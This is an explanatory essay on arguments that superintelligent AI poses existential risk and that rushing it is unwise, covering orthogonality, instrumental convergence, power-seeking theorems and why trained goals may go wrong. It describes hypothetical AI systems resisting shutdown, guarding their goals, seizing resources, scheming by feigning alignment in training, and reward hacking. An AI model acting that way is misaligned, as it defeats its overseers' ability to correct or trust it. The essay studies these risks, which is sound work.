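# Arguments that superintelligent AI poses very large risks and that rushing its adoption is unwise

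## What superintelligence is and how the argument for caution runs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest, including science, strategy and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody has built such a system. Many AI researchers and philosophers, and the heads of some of the companies trying to build one, think it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, and that building and adopting it quickly makes the catastrophe more likely. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported two such warnings, both made on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, called for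 a "speed limit" on AI development.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though authors disagree about which humans to use as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and applies the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans. Superintelligence lies well beyond either standard. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

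An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, review competing definitions and find that hardly anyone restricts the term to extinction. On Bostrom's account, these events differ from other disasters because they affect all or nearly all future generations and the damage is terminal or close to it. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

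An AI is aligned when its goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A perfectly aligned AI can still serve a tyrant, and Vold and Harris add that a machine built to our own moral standards would inherit our failings. The case for caution mostly concerns the more basic question of whether developers can align an AI at all.

"Rushing" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to building, deploying or adopting an AI. A company builds an AI by training it and deploys it by putting it to work, either for customers or internally. Everyone else adopts the AI by handing tasks, decisions and institutions over to it. The distinction matters because a halt to training would not slow the adoption of existing systems, and a dangerous system might do damage inside the company that built it before any outsider had adopted it.

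### How developers make current models

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection of text. To predict trillions of tokens well, a network has to learn grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how people reason, without developers coding any of it by hand.

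The second stage, reinforcement learning, turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Scores may come from human raters, another model trained to imitate those raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and they can also describe the character they want and train the model on that description. But no line of code in the finished system specifies its goal, as a line in an old chess program specifies that checkmate wins. Any goals the model develops result from the adjustments to its weights, and developers must infer them from its behaviour or from partial methods for reading the weights.

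By December 2026 this recipe has produced systems that surpass the best people at some tasks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the most striking case. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents that write code also play a crucial part in AI engineering. Abilities have been uneven, though. *A Definition of AGI* found that the models of 2025 were far ahead of educated adults on some tasks but behind them overall, and later models have improved since.

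### History of the idea

People worried about machines taking control long before modern AI existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities soon after they first appeared, and eventually to take control.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained how people could fail to stop a harmful machine in time. He started from checkers programs that adjusted the weight they gave each feature of a position according to the games they had won and lost. After ten to twenty hours, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its moves,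 and that when a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may realise too late that they should have switched it off. In his example, a bottle factory set to maximise output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Where people cannot interfere in time, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that the machine's purpose is the one they really desire.

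The article closes with a warning about pace. Wiener argued that even someone who thinks incomplete knowledge is better than none cannot simply assume that "the faster we rush ahead to employ the new powers for action," the better things will go. He had therefore stated both the danger and the case against haste by 1960, without deriving one from the other.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, added the idea of runaway growth. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the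 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In a biographical note he wrote for an award ceremony in 1998, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines' takeover.

Others had seen the role of competition by then. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation led by a superhuman machine would come to dominate the rest. Every major power would therefore have to choose between surrendering its government to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to a country that had already done so. Adopting such machines could end human self-government even if they had no wrong goals, as long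 as they governed well and rivals used them.

Bostrom's 2014 book combined these ideas into a systematic case. In 2023 a large group of researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, at the time the three most cited living scientists in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, state the most extreme version of the case in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is only slightly more guarded, giving extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

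Critics reject this whole line of argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the book by Yudkowsky and Soares back to Good and Bostrom, and argues that talk of extinction mainly distracts from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, which a speculative bubble is increasing. The charge of distraction concerns whose interests the thesis serves, so the premises could be true even if the charge is fair. The bubble's huge spending and lagging revenues do bear on how soon superintelligence might arrive. But weak revenues are only indirect evidence of what the systems can do, whereas the systems' mathematical results in 2026 show it directly.

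### The argument in premises

Put as a list, the argument runs like this:

1. People may build superintelligence soon.
2. The goals it acquires in training may not be the ones its developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with people.
4. People could not then correct, stop or redirect it.
5. Competition will lead someone to build it before anyone has solved these problems.
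6. The loss would be permanent.

MIRI supports the opening premise by arguing that nothing keeps AI at the human level once it gets there. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The premise about goals depends on the training process described above and, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, on the assumption that great intelligence does not bring benevolence, which philosophers in the Kantian tradition would dispute. The premise about conflict does not require malice, or even consciousness, because, as Vold and Harris stress, an AI might do harm simply because people stood in the way of something it was pursuing or used resources it needed. For the premise about correction, they cite gorillas, whose future now depends more on human choices than on their own.

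Published versions of the argument differ a good deal in how much they assert. Vold and Harris reconstruct it using only claims about what is possible: people could build a system they cannot control, that system could have goals at odds with theirs, and so people could build a system that threatens humanity's existence. They accept this and still call the risk very low. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, uses premises about what will happen. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) condenses them: some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, some of those systems will seek power, and the power-seeking will add up until it permanently disempowers all of humanity. Carlsmith restricts his argument to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and leaves open whether people might one day do well to give up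 some power by choice.

### Two conclusions with different needs

People conclude from these premises that the risk is very large and that haste is unwise. These conclusions need different support, though it is easy to treat an argument for one as an argument for the other.

For the risk to be very large, all six premises must be likely to hold together. The chance of that is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. With invented figures, six premises at 90% each give about 53%, and six at 70% give about 12%. Moderate doubt about several premises therefore lowers the overall probability quickly, unless there are other routes to the same disaster. Two of the premises matter less here than they seem to. "Soon" affects urgency, but Carlsmith points out that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date. Competition is only one reason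 to expect that someone will build superintelligence before it is safe, and overconfidence alone would be enough.

The claim that haste is unwise gets by on much lower probabilities. It needs a real chance, not necessarily a large one, that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals and that people could not correct it. It leans heavily on permanence, since a mistake that nobody can undo is one that nobody can learn from. But it also needs two things that the list does not contain: that extra time would make the outcome safer, and that waiting costs less than the safety is worth. Write *p*(fast) and *p*(slow) for the chance of catastrophe at each pace, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost of waiting. Slowing down is then worth it, on a simple expected-value reckoning, when

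(*p*(fast) − *p*(slow)) × *L* > *C*.

This condition depends on how much pace changes the risk, not on the risk's overall size. If the chance of catastrophe were 60% at any speed, delay would gain nothing but time. If slowing down cut the chance from 3% to 1%, the case for slowing down could be very strong. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* rightly observes that so grave a danger deserves discussion even at very low probability, but delay needs a stronger justification because discussion requires so little sacrifice.

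Competition adds to the risk from superintelligence, but it also weakens the case for any one company or country to hold back alone, because a less careful rival may take the lead. Racing could therefore look prudent to each competitor even if it is unwise for humanity as a whole. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is a bad bet for the United States even if only its national interest counts, because the country might lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of what it builds. Of these dangers, only loss of control requires a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

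Some people have accepted one conclusion without the other. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, yet he favoured rushing towards them because he thought only a fast-growing civilisation could survive the plagues and asteroids that would eventually come. Altman calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but still wants limits on it. The case against rushing adoption can be made without superintelligence. A ministry or a bank that hands decisions to a system faster than its staff can check them is in the position of Wiener's factory owner, even if the system is no cleverer than they are.

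## Whether a more intelligent system would be a safer one

A mind that surpassed people at science, strategy and everything else would presumably surpass them at ethics too, so it is natural to expect it to behave better. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI systems as people put them to more important uses. Some researchers state it outright, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligence "wouldn't care about our values" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). If she is right, the machine's own intelligence would make up for a developer's mistakes in training, and building more intelligent systems sooner would also make AI safe sooner.

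### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom holds that greater intelligence does not guarantee safety. According to his orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom's usual example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, and which turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

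The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the thesis presupposes an instrumental notion of intelligence, in which intelligence is the ability to attain goals, whatever they are.

People tend to defend the orthogonality thesis as the claim that superintelligent minds with terrible or pointless goals are possible. They then use it as if it meant that developers are likely to end up with such a mind unless they take great care. Bostrom's wording supports only the weaker claim, which equally allows for a superintelligence with the goals of a saint and doesn't establish how likely either is.

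The weak form means that developers cannot infer good conduct from high ability. They have to find out by other means what goals a system has before anyone relies on it, and that takes time, so the weak form alone gives some support to the case against haste. The claim that the risk is very large requires the strong form, and therefore some account of which goals training tends to produce.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

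Much of the evidence for a link between intelligence and morality comes from people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Dung cites this to explain why it is tempting to believe in such a link, and names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But those scientists shared most of their drives, and much of their upbringing, with everyone else, so the example cannot separate the effect of their intelligence from the effect of being human.

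The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful version of this argument, which Dung discusses. Drawing on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a system that became generally intelligent would normally acquire moral sensitivity too, and this sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Railton does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his argument is consistent with the weak form of the thesis, but it casts doubt on the strong form if he is right.

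Other critics object that the argument for existential risk requires a machine that is hard to make sense of. It must be wise enough to overpower humanity against active opposition, yet too foolish to understand the reasons not to. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the wise fool problem and credits it to several earlier writers, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

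Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might give the best available answers about what one ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, while wanting only paperclips. More moral reasoning would not change what it wants. This refutes the wise fool argument, since a machine that understands our reasons and is unmoved by them has made no factual mistake. It is less effective against Railton, because "responding" to moral features might include being moved by them. Whether machines that learn to recognize moral features also learn to be moved by them is then an empirical question, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

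Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might lead to kinder behaviour. An agent might treat people well because doing so serves its own interests, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely to happen unless designers deliberately prepare for it. Self-interest is the least reliable of the three for a superintelligence, because it gives the system a reason to treat people well only while they are useful to it.

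Dung's own evidence for independence comes from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system on almost any reward function, provided that rewards are not too rare, and the system gets better at collecting reward whether or not the behavior being rewarded is worthwhile. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could also learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks no matter which reward function it is trained on. Language models make the question harder because they acquire much of their ability by predicting human text before reinforcement learning begins, and it is unclear what final goal, if any, that first stage gives them.

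### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept each premise on its own, but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each, so nothing follows from the two together.

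Arguments that a superintelligence would escape control assume it has general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, including on ethical grounds, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. Arguments that it could have any goal rely instead on instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. The Go program AlphaGo is highly skilled in this sense but poses no threat, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. To Müller and Cannon, it seems arbitrary to suppose that a machine capable of that thought would not also realise that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

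The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Every mental ability he can think of would serve some goal, so an agent with enough instrumental intelligence already has whatever makes a superintelligence hard to control. He agrees that such an agent could consider whether anything matters more than Go. But an agent can consider a claim without accepting it, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept false claims. For example, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means the number of Go games won, and a very intelligent Go player would see that.

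Häggström also explains why an agent would normally keep its goal after reflecting on it. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so switching is nearly always a mistake. It would switch only for strategic reasons, for example if a more powerful machine promised to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatened to destroy the maximiser if it refused. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not simply rise above its narrow outlook, Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser.

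That answer protects the thesis by definition, but it leaves open whether real machines would have one fixed final goal. People do not seem to have one. Dung suggests that a person's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, or that people and AI systems may differ in this respect.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal does not break the requirement. This argument is about what rationality requires, so it does not settle what a machine would do. If a machine chooses its actions by predicting how many paperclips will result, it will avoid changing its goal, whether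 or not the change would be irrational.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would revise its goals, that would not make people safe, because the new goals could be anything. Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it comes to rest. If the orthogonality thesis holds, it can come to rest almost anywhere, but there is only one resting place if one true morality attracts every intelligent agent. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case developers would need to start the system near a good one. Changing goals would also make testing less informative, because a system's goals could change after a developer had checked them.

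Müller and Cannon's conclusion is milder than their title suggests. They say the standard argument is unsound as it stands, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and they think existential risk from AI is worth investigating. Even if their objection succeeds, it removes only one argument for a very large risk, and much of the case for caution remains.

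### Whether objective morality would help

Häggström says his defence of the thesis would fail if three conditions all held, and he calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The conditions are that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them moves the agent to act on them (moral internalism).

Many specialists accept some of this, but probably few accept all of it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

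He also argues that internalism would give no protection, because it is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might be able to tell anyone what they ought to do, yet feel no inclination to do it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist and could be brilliant, but deny that the professor is sincerely judging anything to be right or wrong. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalists would conclude that it had not meant what it said.

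A moral realist might answer that a machine without genuine moral judgement lacks some knowledge and so is not superintelligent. Withholding that label would not remove the danger, because the machine could still be far better than people at engineering, strategy and persuasion.

It is also uncertain whether objective morality would favour human survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure matters, is true. A superintelligence that obeyed it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so it would take them apart. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for people and animals and letting the rest of the accessible universe be used to produce pleasure.

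### Instrumental convergence

The thesis of instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a superintelligence with a pointless goal could still do great harm. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, and Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book. Bostrom lists these means as survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Müller and Cannon retell Omohundro's example of a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. The machine works out that it needs computing power, electricity and its own continued existence, and it might conclude that the safest course is to take every energy supply for itself or to kill everyone.

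Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis joins two claims that need separate support, as Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad both observe. The first is that having certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might well help him, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

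Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue things useful to their goals so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

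Effort and risk hold back the would-be billionaire, while scruples hold back the would-be bank robber. Effort and risk might restrain a superintelligence much less, since it could acquire money or computing power far more easily. Gallow objects that this assumes something about its desires, because effort and risk deter only an agent that wants to avoid them. He is right, but a machine that minds neither is hardly reassuring. Restraint would therefore have to come mostly from scruples, and whether a machine would have anything like them depends on how developers trained it.

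Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support the dangerous kind of convergence.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to replace these examples with proofs, and a small calculation shows the central idea. Suppose an agent's task can end in any of *N* + 1 final states, one of which is shutdown. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward.

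Nothing distinguishes the states before the draw, so each has the same chance of receiving the highest reward. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one state will be best, and it will be shutdown with probability 1/(*N* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. An integral gives the same answer. If shutdown receives reward *x*, the chance that all *N* other rewards are lower is *F*(*x*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. Averaging over *x* amounts to integrating *u*^*N* from 0 to 1, which gives 1/(*N* + 1). With two alternatives to shutdown, the probability is one in three, and with 99 it is one in a hundred.

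Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a much more general result. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state it visits. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there on, across many possible reward functions *R*:

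Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the power finite when the agent is very patient. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of a shutdown state is 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward that one state has, forever. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random rewards.

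Their theorems start from any beliefs about the agent's reward function, not just independent draws, and consider every version of those beliefs that results from shuffling the rewards among the states. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after another, then at least as many shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown leads to only one future, so nearly any alternative contains a copy of it. This is the precise sense in which "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The agent's patience also matters, because when γ is 0 it looks only one step ahead and, with independent draws, has no tendency to keep its options open.

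Real systems are not perfectly optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result does not require optimality. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, there are three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and death has the highest value in two of them, which matches the one in three above. A similar imbalance arises whenever a decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that for every setting that leads it to choose death, swapping some values produces a setting that leads it to survive. The theorem would not cover a procedure that always chose death, but such a procedure would not have much use. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve,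 because developers want to direct a system to many different tasks.

### From random goals to trained ones

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who do not choose reward functions at random, whereas the practical question is what will happen given the choices they actually make. A change to the earlier calculation supports him. Suppose that a designer fixes the reward for shutdown at the 99th percentile of the distribution and leaves the other rewards random. With two alternatives, shutdown is now best 98% of the time. With 99 alternatives, it is best about 37% of the time, compared with 1% before. A modest amount of deliberate design can therefore offset much of the effect of the number of alternatives, provided that the designer can instil the preference.

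Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, and still reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and all have the same expected value. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. When she has three or more, Gallow finds that she is more likely to choose those that have more predictable results, preserve her present desires, or leave her more choices later.

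Sia's bias towards keeping her desires comes from the same arithmetic as the shutdown case. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She compares one outcome, getting *a* with changed desires, with the better of two others. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes come from the same distribution, the single outcome is the best only one time in three.

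Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if she lives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it. Turner and colleagues reach a different conclusion about death, partly because their model assigns reward to states, and death is one state among many. Gallow lets Sia care about the whole course of events, so dying on the first pull and dying on the fourth are separate outcomes with separate values. Neither description is correct for all agents, and whether an agent tends to avoid death depends partly on how the modeller divides up the possibilities.

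Thorstad exploits the same weakness with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is big enough to contain copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions will favour going in. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy fix for the danger. If it is not, because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in the shutdown case too.

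Thorstad adds that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values if those values were shaped by its history. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a mugger, but it isn't by luck that he is not one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit any of these crimes. The same might be true of a system whose training was reasonably good, if imperfect.

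To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can understand what people want even when they state it badly. On Dung's distinction, however, understanding is the easy part, and a chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power and a strong incentive.

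Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a better reason to think that trained goals might be close to the intended ones. Some writers call human values fragile because they think leaving out a single element, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks dreadful, yet image generators rarely leave out the nose. People leave out whole elements when they write a list from memory, but a network that learns from examples makes smaller errors. People's values also already differ somewhat from one another without causing disaster.

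Grace also doubts that useful systems must pursue their goals relentlessly. A system might make good plans to increase a shop's profits without ever looking for strange new ways to gain influence, because its training gave it a pattern of behaviour rather than an overall quantity to maximise. Her optimism about learned values has one important exception. A system that understood its situation might only pretend to have the values its developers intended, and its real values could then be almost anything.

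These objections show that the theorems alone do not establish a high probability of catastrophe. They do not affect a simpler argument, which does not assume random goals. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even a good goal like fetching coffee therefore gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it cares about and how much. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

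### Counting arguments

Carlsmith made a related argument in a 2023 report on what he calls scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Many final goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, since power makes nearly any long-term goal easier to achieve. Comparatively few goals would lead it to behave well because it wants what its developers want. If training is about equally likely to produce any of the goals that lead to good behaviour, it will probably produce a schemer.

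The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Take a rule that assigns yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits, and train a network on 1,000 of them. There are nearly 17 million (2²⁴) ways to fill in the remaining 24 answers, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would suggest that the network should do no better than chance on the new strings, but a network trained on a simple rule often gets most of them right. Networks generalise because training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the solutions that fit the data is of very little help in predicting which one will emerge.

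Carlsmith had already distinguished the strict version of his argument, which assumes an even choice among goals, from a looser one that he relies on more. In the looser version, there are many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility should be taken seriously until someone gives a reason why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope's example refutes the strict version. It weakens the looser one less, because training could strongly favour some goals without favouring the ones developers intended. If training favours simple solutions, for instance, the result depends on whether "do what these people want" is simpler for a network to represent than a crude goal that earns the same score.

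## Why a system may learn the wrong goal

If training strongly favours some goals over others, a developer needs to know whether it favours the intended ones. Suppose a company trains an AI to handle customer complaints and rewards it for settling them quickly. The AI could become curt because nobody thought to reward courtesy, or it could learn to mark complaints as settled without dealing with them. Even if the reward has no flaw, every complaint in training might have called for a refund, so the AI could learn to hand out refunds and continue when customers need something else.

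The curt AI is a case of value misspecification, in which the objective or reward leaves out or distorts what people want. Marking complaints as settled is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The refunds are a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new situations. A fuller reward would fix the curtness and a stricter check would catch the false settlements, but neither would help with the refunds, because the reward there was already correct.

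### What the objective leaves out

Every objective leaves something out, and usually this does little harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it does a great deal of harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world that all draw on limited resources, and builds a robot whose objective includes only some of those features.

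For example, a clinic might have 100 hours of staff time a week and spend *x* hours on new patients and *y* hours on following up old ones, so *x* + *y* = 100. People value both, with diminishing returns, and their utility is *U* = √*x* + √*y*. A robot draws up the timetable, and its only objective is to increase *x*. If it starts from 20 hours for new patients and 80 for follow-up, *U* is about 13.4. Moving hours to new patients helps at first, and *U* peaks at about 14.1 when the split is even. After that, each hour moved lowers *U* but still raises *x*, so the robot continues until *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, where *U* is 10, well below its starting value.

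The robot cannot stop until no follow-up is left, because taking a little more time from follow-up always raises *x*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof uses the same step for any number of goods. The objective gives follow-up a weight of zero, not a negative weight, and with a shared budget that is enough to eliminate it.

The harm depends on people's preferences. If they valued all hours equally, so that *U* = *x* + *y*, the total would be 100 whatever the robot did, and losing follow-up would not make them worse off. If follow-up were essential to them, so that *U* = ln *x* + ln *y*, utility would fall without limit as *y* approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily bad results under two conditions. First, large changes in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, so that more of the listed goods cannot make up indefinitely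 for less of the others. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough for its loss to be a disaster.

The model also assumes that people always want more of each good, that the objective never changes, and that the robot can fully optimise it. A weaker robot might get no further than about the even split, and so do some good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the result among works that discuss limiting a system's power to optimise to protect against bad objectives.

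Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is very hard to measure, so they optimise for revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens if they optimise for any other pair of the four.

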